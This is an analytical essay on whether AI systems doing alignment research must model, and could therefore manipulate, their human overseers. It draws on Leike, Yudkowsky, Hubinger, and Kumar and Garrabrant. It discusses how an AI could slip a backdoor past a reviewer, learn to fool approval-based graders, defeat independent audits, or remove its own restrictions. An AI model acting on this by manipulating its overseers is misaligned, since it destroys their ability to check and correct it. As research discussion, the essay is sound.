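# Does doing alignment research require an AI to model its human overseers?

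## The argument, its premises and its terms

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of it resembles other machine learning research, in which people write code, train models and look at plots. Some of it is mathematics, and some involves provoking a system into misbehaving in order to find problems before its users do. AI companies now want AI systems to take over a growing share of this work. In automated alignment research, AI systems do the work while people set the aims or check the results.

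Some researchers see a danger in having AI do alignment research. They argue that alignment is about human values and judgment, so an AI that does it well must have a good model of people, including its overseers, and would then be well placed to manipulate them. No single text makes the whole argument. Different people contributed its parts for different purposes, and it takes some care to see which parts anyone has actually defended.

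An overseer is a person, or a group with its procedures, that trains, grades or checks an AI system or can stop it. Some of this work is routine, such as comparing a model's outputs. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, recalled in a December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 50,000 of these human comparisons. Other work is more consequential, such as deciding whether an AI-written research proposal is sound enough to shape the next generation of models.

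### Why companies want machines to do the research

Earlier in 2022 Leike had proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He wanted a system aligned just well enough to speed up the research that would align its more capable successors. His reasons were largely about labor. His team had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel, so automation would let a company turn computing power into alignment progress. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, and it could supply the new ideas as long as people could recognize a good one. Leike found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, and he wondered what the best of a million machine-written ideas would look like.

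Much then depends on how well people can evaluate alignment research. Leike's December essay offers evidence from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Separate committees still agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. He adds that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human researchers couldn't make progress either, since whoever found the solution could not convince anyone else of it. Both points have some force, but committees can agree and still be wrong, because two with the same blind spot will agree about a paper that exploits it. Leike concedes that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and he expects models to learn at some point to fool their human evaluators.

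He was more specific about the work in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on AI safety. He thought that people working on machine learning in general would learn to automate designing and running experiments, and that alignment teams had to automate the decisions, from choosing a research direction to choosing which script to run next. Those decisions require research judgment. The argument about overseers also depends on research judgment requiring knowledge of people, which is a separate question.

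By September 2026, OpenAI had claimed in *Research acceleration* to have an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days. Anthropic had reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Both companies relied on their own measurements.

### Four premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

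1. Alignment research aims at what people want, and people judge the results.
2. Doing it well takes a human model: something in the AI system that lets it predict what people want, believe, approve of or do.
3. The human model it takes is an overseer model, detailed enough to predict how particular overseers will judge an output and where they will err.
4. An overseer model brings the capacity to manipulate, which means changing what people believe or do by exploiting weaknesses in their judgment instead of giving them good reasons.

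Anyone who accepts all four has to accept that a good automated alignment researcher could manipulate the people who check its work.

The most doubtful step in the argument is from needing a model of humans to needing a model of the overseers. Alignment research is concerned with what users, the public or humanity at large want, whereas the overseers may be a few dozen employees of one company. A system could know what most people value without knowing which of those employees read its reports carefully.

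An AI's models of humans can usefully be graded by how much they contain, and an example from Leike can be extended to illustrate three grades. Leike notes that anyone who controls the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor in the trained model, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off. Suppose an AI system has written training code that allows such a backdoor, and a person must approve the code.

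- **General facts about people.** The system has the information that people tire, and that they read a long file less carefully than a short one.
- **The beliefs and errors of a typical person.** It predicts that a typical reviewer has never heard of this attack and will see nothing wrong with the code.
- **The judgment of a particular overseer.** It predicts that this reviewer will go through the data handling line by line, ignore the random-number settings, and approve.

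A system could learn the general facts from a textbook, but to predict the particular reviewer it would need a long record of that reviewer's decisions, or equivalent evidence. Only this most detailed level of knowledge counts as an overseer model. The example also suggests that the argument assumes more than necessary, since a system that knows only what typical reviewers overlook could get the backdoor past most of them. Showing that alignment research requires no overseer model would therefore disprove the third premise, but it would not show that the system is harmless.

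### Two routes to a model of people

One argument, the subject-matter route, is that an AI must model people because alignment research is about people. Another, the grading route, is that an AI comes to model people because people grade its work during training. The two are easy to confuse, and they require different remedies.

The subject-matter route applies to some alignment research but not all. Leike imagines a theorem-proving engine that takes a formal mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample, which an ordinary program then checks. Such an engine would help with any alignment work based on formal mathematics. It needs no model of anyone's values, and it doesn't have to persuade a human grader that the proof is valid. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, is most optimistic about automating research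 that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. He would use a great deal of this research to help automate the rest safely. The first premise, which concerns human aims and human judges, applies most strongly to that remaining research.

Leike writes that a minimal alignment researcher does not need to understand human society "that well". In practice, though, he expects developers to start from a large language model, which has learned to predict huge quantities of human text and already has detailed knowledge of human preferences and values. He lists this knowledge among his reasons for optimism, because developers no longer have to instill it, but mentions that they could selectively damage the model as a precaution.

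The grading route works through a feedback loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the model toward outputs that the second network scores highly. Training therefore reinforces a confident tone if graders reward it, and leaves in place any kind of mistake they miss. The second network is a human model by the definition above, because it is trained to predict approval. It is harder to tell how much of its knowledge of people's preferences the model under training picks up.

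The grading route can lead an AI to model its overseers. Leike's December essay includes a plan to train research assistants and evaluate them on the preferences of alignment researchers. The graders would then be a small group of specialists, the same sort of people who must later decide which AI-written research to trust. But this route doesn't depend on alignment being about people, since the same pressure would arise if engineers graded chip designs by how good they look. If only the grading route is sound, the danger comes from how developers train the system, and they might reduce it by grading differently without changing the research topic.

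### Being able and being inclined

The fourth premise is about capacity (what a system can do), not disposition (what it tends to do). A system that can predict where a reviewer will misread a proof can use that prediction either to hide an error there or to add a sentence of explanation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In a 2021 written conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he described a system that only ever drives red cars. Its work never requires it to drive a blue car, but very little separates it from being able to. He was illustrating how close AI systems that do science can be to abilities they don't use, and the example fits prediction and manipulation about as well. It doesn't show whether a system will ever use such an ability.

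Learning about people because the subject requires it would give a system the capacity to mislead them, without settling whether it is disposed to. The grading route, in which a system learns about people because their approval is the reward, could build both the capacity and the disposition, since the training reinforces successful misleading along with everything else that graders like. This makes the grading route more worrying, though it has less to do with alignment research as a subject.

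### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

In 2023 two podcast hosts asked Yudkowsky why AI systems can't solve alignment for us. He gave several answers, and most of them would hold even if alignment had nothing to do with psychology.

One objection is circularity. Ryan Sean Adams of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, asked in a follow-up session whether people might ask a very intelligent AI how to fix the problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI which wanted to give the correct answer would have to be aligned already, so the plan presupposes the alignment it is meant to produce. That objection applies to any question on which an AI might prefer to mislead people.

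The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds an objection about ability. It argues that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (p. 190, quoted in a critical reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*). On this view, a merely human-level system would fail at the task, and one that surpassed humanity's geniuses would be unsafe to build before the problem was solved. The reply answers that the work doesn't require such a genius, only AI agents that people can trust with year-long machine learning research tasks. Both the quoted passage and the answer concern how capable the system must be, and neither depends on what it knows about its overseers.

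The book's online resources do not fill the gap. MIRI's communications team assembled them, so the wording may not be the authors' own. The page for the relevant chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, refers readers back to the book on this question. A longer page, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, adds the secondary argument that people cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones. It describes the missing expertise as an understanding of intelligence and how to craft it. It mentions overseers in an example of a warning sign, in which lucky developers might catch an AI thinking about which parts of its plan the operators are less likely to understand. Such an AI would be modeling its overseers, but MIRI does not claim that alignment research requires this. The page also describes a failure that can happen without such modeling, in which developers keep asking for new ideas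 until they get a plan too complicated for them to find the flaws.

Yudkowsky also focused on the difficulty of checking when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. Asked whether verifying an alignment solution would be easier than generating one, Yudkowsky said "Basically no." He pointed out that crystallography can test a claim about how a protein folds, but there is no such test for a claim that a method will hold for a superintelligence. He then stated the grading route directly. He said an AI trained on people's votes learns to exploit its readers, and if developers kept making it smarter until he voted its work up, it would have learned how to fool him.

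He lists human psychology among other subjects in both interviews. He told Patel that alignment work involves dangerous domains such as AI design, game theory, computer security and adversarial situations. He included psychology too, but through a remark that language models are already "very, very good" at it because they predict people. That remark describes the AI doing the research more than what the research requires. On Bankless he came closer to stating a requirement, saying that "you've got to understand how humans work" and how hostile people might try to break an AI system. Those people are attackers whom an aligned system would have to withstand, not its overseers, so the remark supports the premise about a human model but doesn't bear on the one about an overseer model.

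His strongest wording comes from an earlier conversation with Ngo, in 2021, where he said that solving alignment for people seemed to require an AI to "model human psychology in tremendous detail". Even there, he did not say whose psychology the AI would need to model or which part of the research would require it.

He would have given a powerful AI a different task. His example on Bankless was nanotechnology, where the system could work only on physics, chemistry and synthesis pathways. He suggested to Patel that it work on biology to make humans smarter, and added that even trying this would probably be fatal.

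## Proposals for a powerful AI that does not model minds

Yudkowsky has preferred a system that works on molecules and leaves people alone since at least 2015. Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed entries on AI alignment, calls such a system a "behaviorist genie". A "genie", in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one that models minds only in as much detail as an approved class of models allows. It could become extremely good at understanding materials and machines while modeling people only crudely. The name comes from the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, when scientists gained little prestige by discussing what goes on inside a human head.

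In the Arbital entry, this genie is meant to produce a "pivotal achievement", a feat large enough to change humanity's prospects, rather than to do alignment research. But the proposal leaves out a model of people to try to prevent the AI from using one to manipulate them, and the abilities the AI loses as a result show what such a model is useful for.

### What the restriction is meant to prevent

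The entry lists programmer manipulation as one of four dangers. According to Yudkowsky's *User manipulation*, an AI that follows instructions has an incentive by default to steer its user toward easy ones, because it forecasts more success in futures where the user gives it those. Such an AI with only a crude model of its user would have the same incentive but less ability to act on it.

Another danger is "mindcrime", or moral harm done inside the AI's own computations. Predicting a person more accurately takes a more detailed model, and Arbital's *Mindcrime* raises the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person is itself a person. An AI trying to predict an unhappy man might run millions of different models of him, some of which could suffer, and delete each one after using it.

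The entry also mentions recursive self-improvement, which should be somewhat harder for an AI that doesn't understand minds. Another topic it mentions is hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. According to Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an AI that imagined one in enough detail might give in to its blackmail. No known task requires a genie to think about aliens, so banning the subject would make it almost no less useful. People are much harder to leave out, because they affect nearly everything on Earth that a genie might work on.

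### Two ways to build it

One design starts with a system that may rewrite itself. An internal check has to detect when a modeling problem is turning into a problem about minds, and route it to the approved models. Suppose the system is designing a vaccine factory and needs to predict when a shipment of glass vials will arrive. The answer depends on a dispatcher, a customs officer and perhaps a strike. The check would have to detect every such case, including models of things that people only partly affect, which make up most of an economy.

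The approved models must also be too simple to be people. To establish this, the genie would need what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that answers either "not a person" or "don't know" about a computation and never clears a person. A test that clears only the empty program meets this definition but is useless. A useful test has to clear human models good enough for the genie's work, and a second test would have to screen every subprogram and every change the genie makes to itself. According to Arbital, this is likely to be difficult because philosophers disagree deeply about which programs would be conscious, and because an AI that can't use the obvious ways of modeling people will turn to the best remaining way, which may be a loophole nobody imagined.

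The entry allows a possible exception, in which the genie might have a fuller model of what some programmers intend, as long as the model isn't good enough to manipulate them. Developers would then have a human model that stops short of an overseer model, which the argument about automated alignment research assumes they can't have. The entry offers no method for finding where the model should stop.

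The other design is a system that uses algorithms people already understand and does not improve itself. Its developers would shape its abilities carefully and never give it much skill at modeling people. They would still have to prevent it from building a human model elsewhere, for instance in a separate program that it writes. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the system starts on it, and never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. This takes constant vigilance, and Arbital gives the example of a system that opens a new area of human modeling every second, with a person checking each one. The design also assumes that developers can select and inspect the system's abilities. Developers of language models know the training algorithm but don't choose each thing the model learns.

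### Why knowledge of people is hard to wall off

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, described the general problem of limiting what an AI models. An epistemic exclusion stops an AI from modeling some part of reality, or permits only restricted, less accurate models of it. He wrote that nobody had investigated how to build one that the AI would keep if it could change its own design.

Keeping an AI ignorant of one thing is difficult because facts depend on one another. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an excellent mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and a number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9, so the system would have to ignore that rule for this one number. It would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. He also imagines an AI that predicts everything in the world except the contents of one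 basement. He expects that many simple attempts at this would result in an AI that builds something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job, because it improves predictions about everything else.

A research system could likewise model people without having a component that anyone would label a model of reviewers. It might keep statistics on which files come back with corrections and how long approval takes. If those statistics let it predict what reviewers will approve, it has a human model.

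Yudkowsky doesn't treat an incomplete exclusion as fatal to the proposal. The exclusion only has to be complete enough for its practical purpose, which doesn't require an AI to model the rest of the world perfectly and people not at all. An AI that learns some information about people might still be far from knowing a particular reviewer's blind spots.

A capable system might also remove the limit itself. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI that notices it cannot think about distant superintelligences, suspects that a hostile one planted the block and is posing as its human creators, and removes the block. The post concludes that exclusions would probably not last, but admits that this is one scenario with obvious objections. The scenario requires an AI that can modify its own thinking, so it counts against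 the self-modifying genie more than against one with fixed algorithms.

### What the genie could not work on

The Arbital entry concedes that limiting how well an AI understands cognitive science, other minds, its programmers and itself would "prevent a number of obvious ways to make progress" on identifying human values. This holds even for the limited commands that a genie receives, because they leave most of their meaning unsaid. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom ordered to fetch water floods the workshop. A human servant would have stopped in time because he would have known what the water was for.

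This is an early and fairly modest form of the claim that alignment work needs human models. The claim is that the restriction rules out obvious approaches to finding out what people value, though not all approaches, and it doesn't involve predicting how overseers will judge the results. The restriction would also limit the genie's understanding of AI minds, including its own, which would make it a poor researcher of neural networks even if no question about human values came up.

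Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later started OpenAI's work on human feedback, commented on the Arbital entry that the idea might become relevant one day but wasn't worth thinking about until people ran out of urgent problems. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the whole world or a group that had taken it over was very well coordinated. So far he has been right about developers, who train their most capable general systems on enormous quantities of human writing.

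He also doubted that the restriction would make control much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but ran into trouble once it started thinking about people. He called such a problem "a super scary bug that indicates something deeply wrong" and expected it to cause harm one way or another.

If an AI leaves its overseers alone only because it can't predict them, its developers have good reason not to run it at all. A defender of the genie can reply that the restriction on modeling minds is meant as a backup. According to the entry, developers would still have to solve most of the problem of corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown. The restriction would then limit the damage if their solution contained a mistake. It would be more useful if the mistake first showed up in a milder form, because developers could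 find and fix it while the system was still ignorant of people. Otherwise the restriction would only hide the mistake until the system learned enough to exploit it.

### Good at engineering, bad at people

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in March 2021, in comments on a draft essay by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted researchers to practice aligning models that already outperformed some people at a task such as giving health advice. Her draft said people would probably eventually need ways to supervise, or justifiably trust, models more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything. Yudkowsky thought it would be preferable to have an AI that is better than people at engineering but "infrahuman in human-modeling-and-manipulation", though he left open whether anyone could build it.

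Cotra called this a fair point and added a footnote saying it could be really good to build a system that was superhuman at certain kinds of engineering but not yet at human level in modeling and manipulating people. She wrote that such a system might reduce the risk from other AI projects before anyone had worked out how to supervise superhuman models in general. In the footnote, the system makes the supervision problem less urgent but does no research on solving it.

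Later in the same comments, Yudkowsky warned about experiments that Cotra had proposed, in which non-experts supervise a model while experts check how well the supervision worked. Cotra assumed that a method that passed this test had a good chance of still working on more capable models. Yudkowsky asked whether the AI in the experiment would be below the threshold for modeling human psychology in detail, and whether researchers were assuming that the method would still work above it. He didn't think the experiments were useless, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions their results might depend on. He had pointed out another condition earlier, that the AI does not anticipate the experts who will check its answers.

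Yudkowsky described much the same situation that Christiano found hard to imagine, in which a method of control works until the AI understands people. He saw this as a reason to keep an engineering system from reaching that point, and also to distrust a control method's success on systems that haven't reached it. Acting on either conclusion would require some way to test when a system has begun to understand people.

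A year later he included the restriction in a longer list of principles for a limited AI, written for an online novel. He described the project in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints the list. The "Behaviorism" principle forbids the machine to model other minds in accurate predictive detail. The reasons given are adversarial alien minds and the possibility that simulated people are conscious. Other principles in the list serve as backups in case this one fails.

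In a passage on legibility, Yudkowsky says the machine should ideally think in concepts close to its operators' own, so that they can read its plans by inspecting its internals. Otherwise it has to explain plans they can't follow by choosing words that will put their brains into a state that counts as understanding. He calls this obviously dangerous and something to avoid if possible. A genie that builds vaccine factories might mostly avoid it. An automated alignment researcher would find that much harder, because most findings about how to train a safe AI are of little use until the people training it understand them.

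### STEM AI

The genie was a sketch with no training method, whereas STEM AI starts from ordinary machine learning. It is one of the designs compared in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) by Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which reveal something of what a network computes, to check that its reasoning stays within those problems. Hubinger reasoned that an AI without complex models of human behavior would be much less able to trick people. For a fuller case, he cites a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, who also argue that human judgment is a more independent check on a system that does not model it.

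Hubinger assessed each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that actually pursued its training objective. He thought STEM AI would probably fail, since the best possible problem solver would tend to acquire subgoals that put it in conflict with people. Inner alignment is whether training can guarantee a model that pursues the intended objective. The hope for STEM AI is that a model that never considers anything outside its sandbox won't develop the bad behavior in practice. The sandbox is not quite enough, because the model could create other models that do consider the outside world. Developers would have to either prevent it from learning to search for ways to reach goals or ensure that any such search ignores longer-term consequences. Hubinger suggested that this could be easier if the model does not represent people, because a model that represents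 agents may become more like an agent itself.

His other criteria are training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a leading team could use it without losing its lead. In 2020 he left open whether STEM AI would meet this criterion, because nobody knew how hard difficult scientific problems would be for machine learning compared with language. A method is performance-competitive if the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. Being limited to technical subjects is a serious disadvantage for STEM AI here, although Hubinger thought that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be valuable enough to make up for it.

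However, Hubinger judged that STEM AI does poorly if people want their first advanced AI to help align the next one. It is the only one of the 11 proposals that "can't be used to do alignment work", because its safety comes from not thinking about people at all, including how to align AI systems with them. It might make things worse by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. Developers might try to use it to work on technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which reproduces a human brain in software, but he was unsure whether they could do this or whether it would help.

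This claim is stronger than the one in the Arbital entry. It is too strong as stated, because Leike's theorem-proving engine would fit inside the sandbox and still be useful for alignment. But STEM AI could not help with questions that depend on what people want, including whether a given theorem captures what they meant by "safe".

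## The 2019 case against human models and the debate it started

Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at MIRI, published the essay Hubinger cited, *Thoughts on Human Models*, in February 2019. They observed that most practical proposals for safe advanced AI had the system learn what people want from what people say, do or approve of, and they wanted researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without human models. Their main argument concerns how much a human check on an AI's work is worth, so it matters for plans to have people check AI-written research, although the essay doesn't discuss AI systems that do alignment research.

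### The independent-audit argument

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving something or deciding that it looks good after a limited time with it. They use "human model" to mean a model of these procedures, such as a network that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. An AI that searches hard for outcomes with a predicted yes will find some that people would approve of but wouldn't want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone aims for it.

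Suppose developers have a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. They aren't sure they have solved the safety problems, but they are confident enough to try. They run the AI in a sandbox on data about a made-up city, then on stranger ones to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Its designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. The developers must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

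Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend partly on whether the AI models people. An AI that doesn't must have relied mostly on its knowledge of transit to find a design that people approve of, so their approval is fairly good evidence that the design is good. An AI with a human model may have won approval partly through its knowledge of the reviewers. The reviewers can't tell how much each kind of knowledge contributed, because they are testing the design with the same judgment that the AI has learned to predict. How often the AI fools them depends on how much easier it is to produce a bad design that looks good than to produce a good one. The developers therefore lose an independent audit, a check that the system couldn't prepare for.

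Suppose an AI without a human model produces 1,000 designs, of which 500 are good. Reviewers pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. That is 450 good designs and 50 bad ones, so 90% of the designs that pass are good. If the AI instead has a human model that lets its bad designs pass as often as its good ones, reviewers pass 450 of each, and only 50% of the designs that pass are good, the same share as before review. In general, passing review multiplies the odds that a design is good by the pass rate for good designs divided by the pass rate for bad ones. That ratio is 9 without the human model and 1 with it. The reviewers would see only that approvals rose from 500 to 900, which looks like an improvement.

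The fall to 50% assumes that the AI uses its human model to get bad designs through. An AI that knew the reviewers' blind spots but wanted to build good transit would not do that. Kumar and Garrabrant answer that people do prefer not to be fooled, but that developers would then be relying on the AI having learned this preference correctly. That seems right, since developers who could be confident it had done so would have little need for an audit.

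Leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem completely. When reviewers catch a flawed design, the developers debug the system and try again, and over many versions this favors systems whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts once per version, not throughout the AI's search for a design. They compare a human model to a stack of past exam papers. A student's score reflects what they know if they learn the material, but if they study only the old papers, it becomes a worse guide to their knowledge as it rises.

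The essay measures independence by the mutual information between the AI's outputs and human judgment, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. This is too crude if taken literally, since any transit system that suits people carries information about them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at DeepMind, made a similar objection in 2021. He argued that an audit checks whether an output accords with people's preferences, so a system that passes must have some information about those preferences. He also thought that losing an independent audit mattered far less than whether the developers had chosen a sound alignment method. Garrabrant said the same year that he had never meant mutual information as the test of whether a system models people.

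A narrower version of the argument still holds. The audit is weaker if the AI knows that reviewers rarely check the maintenance budget, but not if it only knows that passengers hate changing trains.

### Bugs and nearby designs

A separate argument assumes that developers have a correct theory of safe AI but make a mistake in implementing it. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine all the systems that developers might build by accident, arranged by how closely they resemble the intended one. The developers want every system close to the intended one to be safe. A bug changes how a system's behavior depends on what it knows, so the worst accidents are more likely in a system that knows a lot about people.

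One such bug is a flipped sign, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective. The essay uses this as a toy example, in which an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, would be better than one tied to human preferences. Later in 2019, OpenAI described a real instance from an experiment that trained its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. OpenAI had instructed raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. With the sign flipped, the model quickly learned to write only such text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. A system that had learned nothing from the ratings could not have failed in this way. The incident did no damage, but it fits the claim that a bug leads to something worse than gibberish when the system has learned what people dislike.

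The essay also raises the security concern that outsiders could threaten what people value to influence an AI that cares about those values, a risk that doesn't arise with an AI that only solves puzzles. Shah replied that he would rather have an aligned system that someone could threaten than a misaligned one that no one could. The essay gives less space to mindcrime and to the chance that a model of people contains parts that act like agents. According to the essay, human modeling probably makes such parts only slightly more likely.

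The bug that matters most for automated alignment research is one that leads to manipulation. A good psychological model makes it much easier for an AI to break into secure systems, hide activity from developers and manipulate them, because the AI can use it to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error could turn a system that is only able to manipulate people into one that does.

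They don't say how to measure the distance. A commenter on the essay objected with the example of Taylor, a data scientist at a police department. Taylor plans to use logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict which crimes will be solved so that detectives can concentrate on those. The commenter asked whether anyone would call off the project because the result is too close to a system that attempts the perfect crime. Nobody would, but a regression only outputs a probability and cannot act on it. The AI in the transit example already writes plans and argues for them to the people who must approve them. A model of those people would need far less added to it before it could be used to manipulate them, so the claim is more plausible for general-purpose systems than for narrow predictors.

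### Why human models are hard to avoid

Kumar and Garrabrant say that their arguments are not decisive, and suggest that researchers may have neglected this work because it is difficult. Their own example of a transit system shows one difficulty. The system is for people, so it's hard to say what a good one would be without modeling them at all. Even a puzzle contains some information about its designer.

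Another difficulty is telling the AI what to do. Explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, so researchers turned to systems that infer the intended task. Nobody knew how to automate that inference without modeling people. Without human models, developers must turn each useful task into a precise one that doesn't refer to people, either by hand or using systems that don't model people either.

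It is also unclear what a system without a human model would be good for. If an AI solved theorem proving or learned to manufacture things atom by atom, someone would still have to use that to make the future better, and giving everyone access to it would not obviously achieve this. Finally, modeling people may be the best way to perform well for reasons unrelated to understanding the task. Developers may want to reproduce some part of human thinking, and in doing so the system may also pick up information about human preferences.

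"Thoughts on Human Models" concludes that researchers should build human models very well or not at all, and so should decide which early in designing a system. This leaves little room for the compromise in the Arbital entry, where a genie might have a fuller model of some programmers' intentions. The paper also suggests promoting kinds of AI research that make human models less likely to develop by default. An AI trained in a program-generated virtual world seems much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video.

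### Shah's reply

In a comment on the essay, Shah agreed that few people were working on avoiding human models and said he didn't disagree with the reasoning, but he rejected the recommendation. He thought researchers should accept that AI systems will contain human models and work out how to deal with them.

In his main argument, Shah treated choosing an AI's behavior as a search through a very large space of possible behaviors and goals. Each bit of information about what people want halves the space, so 20 bits are enough to pick one behavior out of about a million. Some safety methods supply very few bits. A rule to prefer plans with a low impact on the world, all else being equal, excludes some terrible behaviors but gives almost no information about which of the remaining ones people want. Shah feared that a version strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that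 never does anything, because the rule would use those few bits as if they were enough to determine the right behavior.

On this account, the most useful AI systems get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, whether or not its developers meant to include a human model. Developers who avoid human models therefore limit how useful their systems can be. Shah compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

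This is a good argument that useful work requires a model of humans. It is a weaker argument that the work requires a model of overseers, because the bits Shah counts describe what people want, not where they make mistakes. A system could in principle know a lot about what people want and little about their mistakes. In practice, it would learn what people want largely from their statements, choices and approval, which also contain their mistakes. An AI trained on approved transit designs would learn what passengers need and what reviewers miss from the same data.

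Shah also asked when anyone could accept the lower performance, and saw two possibilities. Countries and companies might coordinate strongly enough to hold back the most useful systems, or one group might get so far ahead that its AI could quickly bring about a pivotal act and keep others from building anything dangerous. In the second case, the AI would have to help that group take over the world without considering how society would respond to its actions. Shah thought this would limit the AI to plans that people had come up with. He thought the second scenario particularly unlikely, though he admitted that his doubts about the plan itself rested mostly on intuition.

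### What Garrabrant came to mean by "close"

Garrabrant and Shah resumed the argument in early February 2021, after users of the forum LessWrong voted on the best posts of 2019 and ranked the essay lower than its admirers had hoped. Garrabrant thought the essay had failed to persuade people mainly because it offered no alternative. He suggested a deliberately unrealistic one, in which an AI that knows nothing about people works out how to turn Jupiter into a computer. The computer would then run a safe procedure that needs more computing power than anyone has.

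He also said that the essay had probably failed to give his true reason. He doubted that anyone could draw a line between safe and dangerous ways of thinking about people. He thought it might be easier to allow only thinking about topics like better transistors or scanning technology, and to exclude people, agency and the wider world altogether. This would rule out much harmless thinking, but that wouldn't matter if enough useful thinking was still allowed.

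Garrabrant and Shah met on 28 February for a public conversation, moderated by Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant said he had changed what he meant by calling human modeling close to manipulation. He still thought a system that models humans might start to manipulate them, but his main concern was now whether overseers could tell modeling from manipulation by looking inside the system.

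He guessed that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to distinguish a model thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model trying to manipulate someone from one thinking about that person for legitimate reasons. A tutor explaining a proof to a student and a fraudster trying to get the student to accept a false one both have to work out which steps the student will question. If inspecting their thoughts can't reveal which is which, a ban on thinking about students is easier to enforce than a ban on fraud.

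This version of the argument does not depend on bugs or on any measure of distance between designs. It requires a reliable way to detect thinking about people, which nobody had in 2021. It also assumes that telling honest from manipulative thinking will remain impossible even as the tools improve. Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its intended work resembles manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

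### The task and the feedback

In the conversation, Garrabrant complained that safety researchers had themselves pushed the field toward human models. One of his examples was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Christiano had proposed a few years earlier. In IDA, AI assistants help a human expert answer questions, and a new AI learns from the answers and then assists the expert in the next round. Another example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI starts out uncertain of its goal and learns it by interacting with a person who knows it.

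Shah replied that systems model people to different degrees, depending mainly on the task rather than on where the training feedback comes from. Developers could use IDA to build an extremely capable physics system that knows little about people, even though people supply its training data. An AI that does sales or marketing would have to learn about people no matter how its developers trained it.

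Garrabrant answered that IDA requires more from people than their knowledge of the task. Even if they could teach a system to solve differential equations without revealing anything about themselves, they would also be overseeing it, and their oversight would bring in much of what makes them human. Shah refined this point by distinguishing feedback on results from feedback on how the system reached them. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, because anyone can check whether a prediction in physics came true. But unless there is a single correct way to give process-level feedback that doesn't depend on human habits, it will contain a lot of information about people, and the system will learn from it.

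If an AI predicts the melting point of a new alloy, a furnace test can check the prediction. If a physicist also reads the AI's reasoning and marks each step as sound or doubtful, her marks show which steps she finds convincing and which she tends to skip. Shah guessed, with made-up numbers, that such process-level feedback might give a physics system 10 times as much information about people and a sales system 1% more. He provisionally accepted Garrabrant's point for systems that do something like physics.

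Developers could avoid this by grading only results. They could even do so with IDA or with debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Both men thought this would mostly defeat the purpose of these methods, since overseeing the reasoning is supposed to make them safe.

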